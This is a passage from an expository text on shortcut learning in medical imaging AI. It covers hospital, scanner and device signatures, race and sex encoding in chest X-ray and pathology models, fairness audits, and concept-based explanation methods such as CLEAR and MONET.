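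A model that recognized broken bone should still have separated most of the matched patients with fractures from those without. The result is strong evidence that most of the model's apparent skill came from the matched variables, or from parts of the image that correlate with them. But matching changes which patients are compared and doesn't change the images, so it can't show which pixels the model used. The hospital-process variables are nonmedical features.

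Chest drains are an omitted finding, like the chest tube in the invented pneumothorax model. DeGrave reports that subgroup analyses showed that pneumothorax models relied on drains, which doctors insert after they have found the collapsed lung. A model that detects drains therefore works best for patients who are already being treated and need it least. Suppose a test set has 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax, 80 of them with a drain. If the model detects 95% of the cases with a drain and half of the others, it detects 86 of the 100. That total doesn't show that the model misses 10 of the 20 untreated patients.

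Patients with and without drains may also differ in how much of the lung has collapsed, so a gap between the two groups doesn't prove that the drain caused it. Erasing the drain from the image would test whether it did.

COVID-19 models became the most widespread example. In a 2021 study that forms a chapter of the dissertation, DeGrave and colleagues found that models that detect the disease on chest X-rays relied on confounders instead of signs of disease in the lungs. DeGrave describes the wider problem as reliance on artifacts specific to the source of the images. If most positive images come from one collection and most negative images from another, any difference between the collections predicts the label. Some of these artifacts are nonmedical features with obvious names, such as markers, and others may be unnamed signals.

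Developers were unlikely to find such artifacts with their own checks. DeGrave notes that several groups reported only one to three attribution maps for their COVID-19 models. Wu and colleagues cite a systematic review in which none of 62 fully evaluated COVID-19 imaging models was fit for clinical use, because of bias or flawed methods.

### Care processes in the labels

A model can also pick up a care process through its labels, because a diagnosis code reflects who ordered which test and how the hospital recorded the result, as well as what the patient had. Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from CT scans of the arteries in the lungs to predict 221 conditions listed in patients' health records. They then matched each classifier to the closest of 376,194 observations taken from radiology reports.

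Only 97 different observations filled the 221 top places. One phrase about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Calcified arteries are common in older people, who also get more infections, so the phrase is probably a proxy for age or general ill health.

For 86 of the conditions, the researchers restricted the bank to evidence that clinicians considered relevant. The average AUROC was 0.751 with the restriction and 0.741 without it, so the classifiers didn't need the irrelevant observations to perform as well. The ranking shows which named observation lies closest to a classifier's direction, but not what would happen if the calcium disappeared from the scan. The audit could find calcification because it was in the vocabulary. The audit couldn't name a scanner's noise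 pattern, because radiology reports don't mention it.

### Ink and rulers in skin photographs

The clearest test of whether a model uses such features comes from dermatology. Winkler and colleagues studied a skin cancer system that already had European market approval. As DeGrave describes the experiment, they compared the system's outputs before and after applying gentian violet, a surgical ink, to the patient's skin. The mole was the same in both photographs, so a change in the output shows that the system used the ink. DeGrave reports that it relied partly on the ink.

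Ink on the skin is a nonmedical feature, but it can predict melanoma in a collection of clinical photographs for the same reason as in the example of the invented skin clinic. A model that learns this link can overestimate the risk of a harmless mole that someone has marked. Clinics can photograph moles before marking them to avoid this problem.

Rulers could cause the same problem. A dermatologist who places one beside a mole usually has a reason to measure it, so the ruler is evidence of suspicion. The ink experiment would also work for rulers, because a photographer can take one picture with the ruler and one without. Other features are harder to remove. DeGrave cites experiments with edited photographs which found that dermatology models had learned to use the skin around the lesion. A photographer can't leave that skin out of the picture, although a developer can crop most of it.

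### Hospital signatures in cancer slides

Each pathology laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue a little differently. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) discusses the patterns these differences leave in cancer slides and their effects on models. These hospital signatures have nonmedical causes that are easy to name, such as the scanner or the brand of stain, but the patterns themselves are often too subtle to describe.

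*Biased data, biased AI* measured the signatures in 8,579 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained only on images of everyday objects identified the contributing institution with 70% accuracy. A network with the same structure, trained to recognize cancer types on TCGA slides, reached more than 86%.

Both figures measure what information a network encodes. The first shows that a network can pick up the signatures without any training on medical images. The second is harder to interpret because hospitals contributed different cancers to TCGA, so features that identify the cancer also narrow down the hospital.

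Many pathology tools now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on unlabeled slides. The model turns each tile, a small square of tissue, into a list of features, and developers train a small classifier on those features for each diagnosis. A hospital signature in one model's features can therefore affect many products.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five medical centers. For each tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar features, then divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its center. A ratio below 1 means that more of these tiles shared the center than the cancer type. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had a ratio of 0.74, lower than its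 predecessor's 0.84. A simple classifier predicted the center from Phikon-v2's features with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the cancer type.

De Jong and colleagues also looked at the errors of a classifier that assigns each tile the most common cancer type among its neighbors. All five centers had supplied breast and colon cancer tiles, so if the center had no effect, one in five of the neighbors behind a wrong answer would come from the tile's own center. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbors came from that center. Because the neighbors determine this classifier's answer, the result is evidence that it uses features that distinguish centers. Other classifiers can give those features less weight, so the result doesn't apply to every tool built on Phikon-v2.

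The signatures were still there in 2026. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 models on 20,400 tiles of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer. For each tile, they measured the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same tissue class (tumor or normal) from other hospitals, d₁, and to the five nearest tiles of the opposite class from the same hospital, d₂. The margin is

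(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

The margin is positive if a tile's position depends more on its tissue than on its hospital, and negative if it depends more on the hospital. For distances d₁ = 0.2 and d₂ = 0.3, the margin is 0.2. The table shows six of the 20 models, plus a network trained on everyday photographs. Each accuracy is an average over the classes and comes from a simple classifier that uses the nearest tiles.

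| Model | Accuracy for tumor or normal | Accuracy for hospital | Median margin | Tiles with margin of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
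| Everyday photographs | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Hibou-L and Virchow2 recognize tumors about equally well, so accuracy on the medical task is a poor measure of the hospital's influence. For a typical tile in Hibou-L, tissue of the same type from another hospital lay about 2.6 times as far away as tissue of the opposite type from the same hospital. Even the best models had some tiles for which the hospital mattered more than the tissue type. The network trained on everyday photographs encoded the hospital slightly less clearly than any of the 20 pathology models, which suggests that training on slides strengthens the hospital signature along with the medical content.

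Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' features to test whether they would use the hospital signature when making a diagnosis. They varied how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training set, from not at all to perfectly. The classifiers performed worse as this planted shortcut grew stronger, but the loss was generally smaller for models with higher margins. When the test images came from hospitals represented in training, the rank correlation between margin and robustness to the shortcut was 0.88 to 0.93 on three collections.

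The same test on prostate biopsies from two hospitals used four models that summarize whole slides. Over the full range of matches, MOOZY lost the least above-chance performance (6.5%) and Prov-GigaPath lost the most (24.5%). These experiments show that a diagnostic model built on the features will use information about the hospital if the hospital helps predict the diagnosis in the training data. They don't show that a particular product does this, since that depends on the data its developer used.

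Changing the stain on a slide tests a finished classifier more directly. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* simulated four staining conditions on the same slides and ran 306 classifiers for microsatellite instability, a genetic property of tumors that can guide treatment. The tissue stayed the same, so any change in a classifier's output must come from the simulated stain. The classifiers' AUROCs on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911 and were only weakly related to robustness, with a correlation of −0.28. The most accurate classifier will therefore not necessarily tolerate another laboratory's stain.

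### Fingerprints of identical machines

Buying the same machine for every hospital may not solve the problem. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) compared four devices of the same commercial model. They are used for photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The four devices differed in sensor noise, laser energy and probe membrane, and some had broken or mistimed sensors.

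Bender and colleagues corrected the images from two of the devices for the artifacts they knew about. The corrected images looked much more alike, but a network could still identify the device with an AUROC of 1.0. When the network received only a 3 by 3 millimeter patch, about 1% of the image, the AUROC was 0.98 with all six light wavelengths and 0.74 with one. The remaining device signal was spread across the image. The researchers could name several of the original artifacts, such as streaks from a broken sensor, but not the signal that remained after correction.

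The researchers then tested whether models used information about the device when detecting peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, in a study of 295 people. They trained models on subsets of these people, varying how strongly the device was linked to the disease. They measured the link by the phi coefficient, which is 0 for no relation and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. If each device examined 100 people, and 75 of those on the first device had the disease but only 25 on the second, phi would have a size of 0.5.

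A model trained on data with a link of that size between device and illness did well on test data with the same link or a stronger one, but its AUROC fell steadily as the link in the test data weakened and then reversed. It tended to classify people scanned on the first device as ill and people scanned on the second as healthy. A model trained without the link performed about equally well on all the test sets. Models trained on data with a perfect link classified patients entirely by device. The bias was visible even at a phi of 0.25, which corresponds to about 62 ill people out of 100 on one device and 38 on the other.

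A small hospital study could easily have an imbalance of that size by chance. Bender and colleagues point out that the device was also much easier to recognize than the disease, for which the AUROC was about 0.77. The model would probably rely less on the shortcut if the medical signal were strong. The two devices in the disease experiment were different versions of the same model, so part of the fingerprint may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

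Attribution maps were informative in this study. In models trained with stronger links, the average heat moved from the tissue toward the area above the skin, and with a perfect link it formed an arc that matched a known noise pattern. But the researchers knew the shape of the noise and had a model without the shortcut for comparison, advantages a clinician normally lacks.

Using a single device doesn't remove the risk either, because sensors wear out and technicians update software and replace parts. If researchers examine healthy volunteers in spring and patients in autumn, the sensor's age can predict the disease.

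Other radiology studies report only how much performance falls on unfamiliar equipment. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centers, in which the models' AUROC fell by an average of 0.05 when they were tested on another manufacturer's scanner or another scanning protocol. The models may have relied on a shortcut, or they may have learned the right signs of cancer but detected them less reliably in images with different contrast. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

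### Hospitals also differ in their patients

One objection is that knowing which hospital a patient attends can provide real medical information. Cancer is more common among patients at a cancer center than at a general clinic. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that links between device and disease can arise because different populations attend different sites. In the earlier pneumonia example, 30% of the X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, compared with 2% of those from hospital B. If a model ignored this difference, its estimates would be too low at A or too high at B.

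Using the local rate of disease is reasonable, but inferring it from a marker in the image is a poor way to do so, because a developer can enter the rate explicitly and update it when the patients change. A model that infers the rate from the image may use one that is years out of date, and will apply it at a new hospital with a similar scanner. A radiologist who knows that pneumonia is common at hospital A may also count that fact twice, not realizing that the model's score already includes it. Knowing which hospital an image came from also doesn't help distinguish that hospital's ill patients from its healthy ones.

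A second version of the objection is that features that identify the hospital could partly describe the tumors, because specialist hospitals may treat more advanced ones. This probably explains some of the results for TCGA, where hospitals contributed different cancers. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital label combines several factors.

Two observations suggest that equipment accounts for much of the signature, at least in the data where researchers could check. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted features from Phikon-v2 for lymph node tiles from five Dutch centers. Features from the three centers that used the same scanner model clustered together, while the other two centers, which each used a different scanner, formed separate clusters. Differences between patients would be unlikely to follow the choice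 of scanner. In the photoacoustic study, some differences between devices appeared in a water tank with no patient present.

### Normalizing, balancing and retraining

One established remedy is stain normalization, which adjusts the colors of every slide toward a common reference. Another is to vary the colors randomly during training, which makes any one shade less informative. But Grisi and colleagues cite evidence that hospital differences persist in current foundation models. Color is only one part of a signature, and normalizing it doesn't remove differences in sharpness or tissue thickness. The photoacoustic corrections had the same limitation. They removed the artifacts that people could see, but the network still identified the device from what was left.

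Matching and balancing leave the signature in the image but make it useless for predicting the label. Bender and colleagues got a fair model by excluding people until the proportion with the disease was the same on both devices. The network's early layers still encoded the device, but this had no noticeable effect on the diagnosis. Excluding patients makes an already small study smaller and may make the model's predictions less reliable. The remaining encoding could also matter if another team reused the network's features for a new task with unbalanced data.

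Training on images from many hospitals, an often suggested remedy, can create the shortcut as well as weaken it. A model trained on pooled images from two hospitals can learn that one has more pneumonia than the other, which a model trained at only one of them can't. Bender and colleagues expect using many devices to help, because no single device's fingerprint then predicts much, but only if each device contributes enough images and a similar mix of healthy and ill people.

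Filiot and colleagues say that larger and more varied training collections have made pathology foundation models more robust, even without any method aimed at differences between hospitals. But all 20 models that Grisi and colleagues tested still encoded which hospital an image came from.

Recent work therefore retrains the foundation models themselves. Filiot and colleagues, who work mostly at a company that releases such models, retrained ten of them. The models' average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on a later version of the robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts only neighbors that match a tile in either tissue or hospital, but not both. Phikon-v2's clusters in the lymph node data followed the hospital before retraining and the tissue afterward, although none of the five hospitals had supplied images for the retraining. All ten models also did slightly better on a set of slide-level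 tasks, where the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The gains in robustness were uneven, and the older Phikon only went from 0.01 to 0.24 on the lymph node data.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports similar gains. Contrastive training pulls the features of matching images together and pushes those of other images apart. The index rose by 0.05 to 0.37 for every model tested, and the retrained models scored close to 0.9. On tiles from TCGA, the share of neighbors with the same tissue class fell a little for every model. Filiot and colleagues found no such drop in their tests, but some loss would make sense if hospital signatures overlap with real differences in tissue.

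A model with a high index can still carry the hospital's signature. Virchow2 scored 0.81 on the lymph nodes in the test by Grisi and colleagues, but a simple classifier could still identify the hospital with 95.7% accuracy. Across the models they tested, a higher index was associated with smaller losses from a planted shortcut. It is less certain that this relation holds for models retrained specifically to raise the index, and repeating the planted-shortcut test on those models would help settle the question.

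Grisi and colleagues state that their margin can't identify a confounder that nobody has specified in advance. A laboratory can compute the margin for the hospital or the scanner because both are in its records. If the confounder is a batch of stain that nobody recorded, the laboratory can't compute the margin for it or balance its training data by batch.

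## Models that read race, sex and age from images

Hospitals record patients' sex and age, and often their race, along with the scanner used. Neural networks can predict sex, age and race from medical images. Radiologists can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray too, but they can't see race in one, and researchers have only partly explained how networks predict it.

### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

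In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social, political and legal category rather than a biological one. They compared Black and White patients, and included Asian patients where there were enough of them.

The study used nine image collections. Three were chest X-ray collections with more than 220,000 images each: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and one from Emory University in Atlanta. The others contained chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

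On chest X-rays, the main network reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 for new patients from the collection it was trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other two collections. On chest CT, the AUROC was 0.96 on the original collection and 0.87 and 0.90 on two others, each covering fewer than 600 patients. It was 0.81 on mammograms. The paper gives both 0.91 and 0.87 for hand X-rays, and that collection had only 691 images.

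Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested whether radiologists can identify a patient's race, sex and age from a chest X-ray. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, viewed 480 X-rays balanced by all three attributes. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. A probe on CheXzero, a chest X-ray foundation model, identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. The radiologists had no training in this task, so the test doesn't show that people could never learn it.

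### The search for a cause

Gichoya and colleagues first checked whether the networks were relying on familiar traits that differ on average between racial groups, such as body build. They trained simple models to predict race from these traits, without the images.

| Information given to the model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
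| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these predicted race nearly as well as the images did. The image models still reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with a similar body mass index, and 0.91 to 0.95 on X-rays labeled as having no finding. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers also cut off the brightest pixels, where bone appears. The AUROC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95, although some bone may have remained visible.

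One network, trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, scored much lower, at 0.75. Differences in disease may therefore contribute more than the table suggests, or the network may have had fewer training images, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding some.

The researchers then degraded the images. A low-pass filter removes fine texture and keeps broad shapes, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks could predict race from either kind of image, even after strong high-pass filtering had removed every recognizable structure and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were looking at an X-ray. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 when the researchers shrank the images to 160 by 160 pixels, and it was still better than chance at 4 by 4. Blurring lowered the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

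Cropping didn't locate the signal either. When the team divided X-rays into a three-by-three grid, removing any one square made little difference, and one square alone was usually almost as good as the whole image. Covering the regions that attribution maps highlighted lowered the AUROC to no lower than 0.67. One would expect this from a signal spread over the image, like the scanner noise in the earlier SHAP example.

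Other kinds of imaging gave different results. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well to another institution. The researchers concluded that the networks inferred race from known confounders. On heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports very accurate race prediction, mostly from image regions outside the heart. Attribution maps highlighted image artifacts and fat under the skin, and accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images. People can name features like fat and artifacts, so the race signal is easier to describe in some kinds of imaging than in others.

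### How the image was taken

Part of the signal that lets models predict race from chest X-rays seems to come from how staff take the images. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) calculated the percentage of pixels at each shade of gray in each of 298,827 X-rays. These percentages contain no information about where anything is in the image, yet a model given only the percentages predicted race with an AUROC of 0.77. The shades depend on the exposure and the voltage of the X-ray tube as well as on the patient's body, so the percentages alone can't separate the effects of the machine settings from those of the body.

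*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work by Lotter that found technical settings to be major contributors to race prediction. One of these settings is the view, which is whether the beam passes through the chest from front to back or from back to front. Patients too ill to stand usually get the front-to-back view, so the view reflects how sick a patient is and which department ordered the X-ray.

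Gichoya and colleagues doubted this explanation because networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could still predict race. They also argued that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had their X-rays taken in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That presumption is weak, because patients at one hospital can differ in how often they are X-rayed in bed. Even so, acquisition settings probably don't explain everything, since the gray-level counts gave 0.77, well below the 0.97 or more that networks reach with the full image.

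In *RadDiff* (2026), the developers trained a network to predict race and selected X-rays that it classified as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. A second system compared the two sets and listed their differences in the language of radiology reports. For the White set, it listed implanted ports and breathing tubes in particular positions. For the Asian set, seven of its top ten differences described normal findings. The developers conclude that race prediction depends largely on nonbiological confounders.

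The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Two sets of images can differ in ways the network did not use to separate them, and nobody removed the ports and reran the network. The system's first answer was right 47% of the time on its developers' own benchmark. It also describes differences in the terms of radiology reports, so it would probably miss a pattern that radiologists have never described.

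### A label without a description

The signal that lets models read race from chest X-rays is the clearest known example of a feature radiologists have no name for. They don't see it, so it isn't in any list of radiological findings or any concept set drawn from one. If a pneumonia model used this signal, its explanation could score consolidation, opacities and effusion correctly and still omit something that changed the diagnosis.

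A developer could add "Black patient" as a concept, using hospital records for the labels, but this wouldn't identify the pattern in the image that predicts race. A TCAV vector trained on X-rays of Black and White patients would also reflect differences in view, exposure and age. It could show that a model is sensitive to something that differs between the two groups, but a clinician still couldn't check the concept against the image.

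Gichoya and colleagues mainly trained networks to predict race. Their results show that the images contain information about race, but not that diagnostic models use it, so a concept-based explanation of a diagnostic model may not need to include race.

### Whether disease models use it

Glocker and colleagues trained a probe to predict race from the frozen features of chest X-ray models, and ran the same probe on two networks never trained on X-rays. The table gives the AUROC for separating each racial group from the other two in CheXpert.

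| What the network was trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs can't have learned to use race for diagnosis, yet race could be predicted from its features as well as from the disease model's. The probe results are therefore not evidence that training for diagnosis strengthened the signal. When the researchers trained one network to predict race, sex and disease together, the AUROC for race and sex rose, but disease detection didn't improve. They also plotted the main directions in which the disease model's features vary and saw no link between race and the direction that separates ill from healthy patients. Statistical tests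 found some small associations, however, and the team concludes only that it found no strong evidence that the model uses race for diagnosis.

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports that a foundation model's features differed more by sex and race than those of a model trained only on CheXpert. In *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2025) say the foundation model may be unsafe for clinical use because its performance differed between patient groups. More than 700,000 of its roughly 800,000 training X-rays came from India, which may have contributed to these differences, but the model's weights aren't public and the team couldn't trace the cause.

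In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether disease classifiers use the information about patient characteristics in a network's features. They computed features for 230,697 MIMIC-CXR X-rays with six networks and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic. For race, this roughly means shifting the features until Black and White patients have the same average. They then retrained a simple disease classifier on what was left and measured how much its AUROC fell.

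Removing sex lowered the model's AUROC by less than 0.001, although a probe could predict sex from the features with an AUROC of 0.94. The probe reached 0.83 for race, and removing race lowered the model's AUROC by 0.0015. The probe was less accurate for heart failure, with an AUROC of 0.77, but removing heart failure lowered the model's AUROC by 0.018, twelve times as much as removing race. The characteristics whose removal had the largest effect were mostly those linked to the findings in the patients' records, which makes clinical sense.

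The original classifier may have relied on race more than the small loss of 0.0015 suggests, because the retrained classifier could replace the lost information with other features that correlate with race. The subtraction was also linear, and a small neural network could still read race from the adjusted features with an AUROC of 0.91. However, a nonlinear removal test on five characteristics left race and sex at the bottom of the ranking.

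### Same ranking, different errors

The AUROC can also hide an effect of race, because it measures only how a model ranks patients. Suppose two healthy patients in group A score 0.2 and 0.4, and two ill ones score 0.5 and 0.7. In group B, every score is 0.2 higher. The AUROC is 1.0 within each group. But if the model flags everyone above 0.45, it flags neither of the healthy patients in group A and one of the two in group B.

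In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public networks. Within MIMIC-CXR, no model's AUROC differed significantly by race, but the false-alarm rate did in 107 models. In the median model, the group with the highest rate had 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the lowest. In CheXpert, the false-alarm rate differed significantly by race in 54 models, and the median difference was 6 per 100.

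A nonsignificant result does not rule out real differences in ranking. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC typically had to differ by more than 0.08 between race groups to count as significant. The median difference was 0.060, and chance alone would produce about 0.046. The 2026 removal study found an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between race groups in the same collection, and much of that gap could also be due to chance.

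Unequal error rates don't prove that a model uses race. Glocker and colleagues measured how often a model wrongly labels sick patients as having no finding, a mistake that can delay treatment. With the overall rate set at 20%, the rate for Black patients was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When they resampled the test patients so that the race groups matched in age and disease prevalence, the rates fell to 20% and 21%. Most of the difference therefore came from differences in age and disease prevalence between the groups. A gap remained for pleural effusion. In the resampled CheXpert data, the model detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

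### Encoding and fairness at new hospitals

The best evidence that encoding age, race and sex matters comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR with different settings and training methods, then measured how well a probe could read these attributes from the models and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. The correlation between these two measures was 0.82 for age in models that predict "no finding" and 0.71 for race in models that detect effusion.

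A correlation across models doesn't show that encoding demographic information causes the gaps in error rates between groups, since a training setting could change both. Some of the training methods, though, deliberately removed demographic information from the features, and they narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUROC. However, among models for "no finding", the fairer ones gave risk estimates whose accuracy differed more between groups.

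Models that were fair at one hospital were often not fair at others. The researchers compared fairness gaps in MIMIC-CXR with those in other collections for 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic. In five of them, models with smaller gaps in MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps in new collections, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in MIMIC-CXR.

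That result is a reason to remove the signal where possible, and Sutariya and Petersen tested simple ways of doing so. They blacked out everything but the lungs and a margin around them, cropped the X-ray to a box around the lungs, or adjusted the contrast. On new MIMIC-CXR patients, none of these changed the probe's AUROC for race much from 0.64. On CheXpert, cropping lowered it from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out the surroundings lowered it to 0.57 but also lowered the AUROC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70.

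The researchers recommend cropping, but the benefit is small and may be overstated. They trained the probe on MIMIC-CXR, so a lower score on CheXpert could mean that the probe transferred less well, not that the features contained less information about race. Their score before cropping was also well below the 0.78 to 0.80 in the earlier table. They used only frontal X-rays, one per patient, and varied the images during training, all of which may have weakened the signal. The two studies also used different test patients, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

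### Skin and tissue

Unlike the race signal in X-rays, anyone can see skin tone in a photograph, and dermatologists have a scale for it, the Fitzpatrick types I to VI. A developer can easily add it to a concept set. Skin tone can still distort existing concepts, as with the redness labels that annotators applied less often to dark skin.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign and found no significant difference by skin type in AUROC, missed cancers or false alarms. But only 689 of the 5,000 test images with a recorded skin type showed type V or VI, and the AUROC typically had to differ by more than 0.074 to count as significant, so the test could have missed a difference that matters to patients. Age had a much clearer effect. In the median model, false alarms differed by 32 per 100 benign lesions between age groups. A model may reasonably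 give older patients higher scores because they have more skin cancer, but applying one threshold to all ages then produces many more false alarms among them.

Pathology models can predict race indirectly, using the hospital signatures described earlier. If one hospital has a larger share of Black patients than another, a model that recognizes only the hospital can predict race in their combined images, just as a model could predict pneumonia in the earlier X-ray example. Testing within each hospital can show whether the tissue itself contains information about race.

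### Is encoding a hazard in itself?

Gichoya and colleagues call models' ability to detect race in medical images "an enormous risk for all model deployments". A clinician who can't see race in an X-ray won't notice when it influences a model's diagnosis. Developers can't easily stop a model from detecting race either, because it can still do so after images are filtered, cropped or made noisy. The team also writes that models appear to use this ability to produce different outcomes for different groups, but its experiments don't show that, and it acknowledges that it did not establish any new differences in performance.

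Glocker and colleagues argue that no method of inspecting a model can replace a well-designed validation study, and they cite work showing that a fair model may sometimes need information about group membership. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* gives the example of sex, which directly affects the risk of breast cancer. In that study's chest X-ray tasks, race is more likely to be linked to disease through factors such as income, which vary by place and over time. A model that uses race as a stand-in for these factors may make errors at another hospital.

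Image features that no one has named can even help reduce a disparity. Glocker and colleagues mention networks that predict patients' pain from knee X-rays, which offers a way to reduce unexplained racial differences in pain. Removing everything that correlates with race could also discard such evidence.

Measured errors are the better test of harm, provided the labels are right. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White patients have an effusion, and the radiology reports miss it in 20 of the Black patients and 5 of the White patients. A model that reads race from the image and reproduces the reports exactly would show no errors in an audit based on those reports, even though it misses four times as many effusions in Black patients. Glocker and colleagues warn that resampling can't correct such labels and that someone would have to relabel the images.

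A model's encoding of race, sex or age is therefore a good reason to audit it, but not evidence that it harms anyone. Auditors also need to know each patient's group, and of the six public chest X-ray datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues used, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert include race.

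## Larger vocabularies drawn from reports and papers

A concept set of ten or twenty findings leaves out most of what clinicians write about images. Radiology reports and medical papers contain hundreds of thousands of descriptions, which researchers have begun to use as ready-made concept sets. A bank of phrases from thousands of reports almost certainly includes the chest tube, which a short list may omit. A model trained on images together with their text can score any image against any phrase, so nobody has to label images for each phrase.

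### Scoring an image against a phrase

The chest X-ray model in *CLEAR* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the method. According to the *CLEAR* model page, the developers trained two networks together on 873,342 pairs of X-rays and reports from 239,091 patients. One network turns an X-ray into a list of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training makes the two lists more similar if the X-ray and report belong together, and less similar if they don't. Afterward, the similarity between the lists measures how well a text fits an image.

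The developers then used a language model to split each report into short observations, so a report of a raised diaphragm, a tiny effusion and no pneumonia became three phrases. This produced a bank of 368,294 different phrases.

For a new X-ray x, the software computes its similarity to every phrase, sⱼ(x). It uses these similarities to weight a second set of vectors, eⱼ, in which a separate language model represents the meaning of each phrase:

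h(x) = Σⱼ sⱼ(x) eⱼ, scaled to length 1

A prediction layer with weights w then computes the raw score for a diagnosis as w · h(x) plus a constant. Since w and the phrase vectors eⱼ lie in the same space, ranking the phrases by w · eⱼ shows which ones align most closely with the diagnosis.

An invented example uses a bank of three phrases and represents each phrase's meaning with two numbers: "pleural effusion" (1, 0), "fluid at the left base" (0.8, 0.6) and "calcified aorta" (0, 1). An X-ray has similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to them. The sum of the phrases, weighted by these similarities, is (0.82, 0.34), or (0.92, 0.38) after scaling to length 1. If the weights for heart failure are (2, 0.5), the X-ray's raw score is about 2.0. With the same weights, the phrases score 2, 1.9 and 0.5, so "pleural effusion" ranks first.

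That ranking is the same for every patient, because it depends only on the weights. Multiplying each phrase's weight by its similarity for this patient gives what the phrase added, which is 1.0, 0.76 and 0.05 before scaling.

The model can also make a diagnosis without a trained prediction layer, a method called zero-shot prediction. It compares h(x) with the text vectors for, say, "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis", and picks the closer one.

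### From skin photographs to chest X-rays

The approach began in dermatology with MONET, a model described in *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature* (2024). Wu and colleagues credit it with showing that concepts derived automatically from 105,550 pairs of skin images and text can support audits of datasets and models. The vocabulary doesn't have to be medical, because a user of such a model can type in "ruler" as easily as "blue-white veil".

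MONET audits a classifier by grouping similar-looking images, finding the groups with the most errors, and checking which phrases distinguish those groups from the others. An unrelated network does the grouping so that the audited model's blind spots don't affect it. Han and colleagues used the same procedure on CLEAR's pneumonia predictions. In the group with the most errors, the distinguishing phrases described scarring-like patterns in the lungs and collapse of the lingula, a small part of the left lung.

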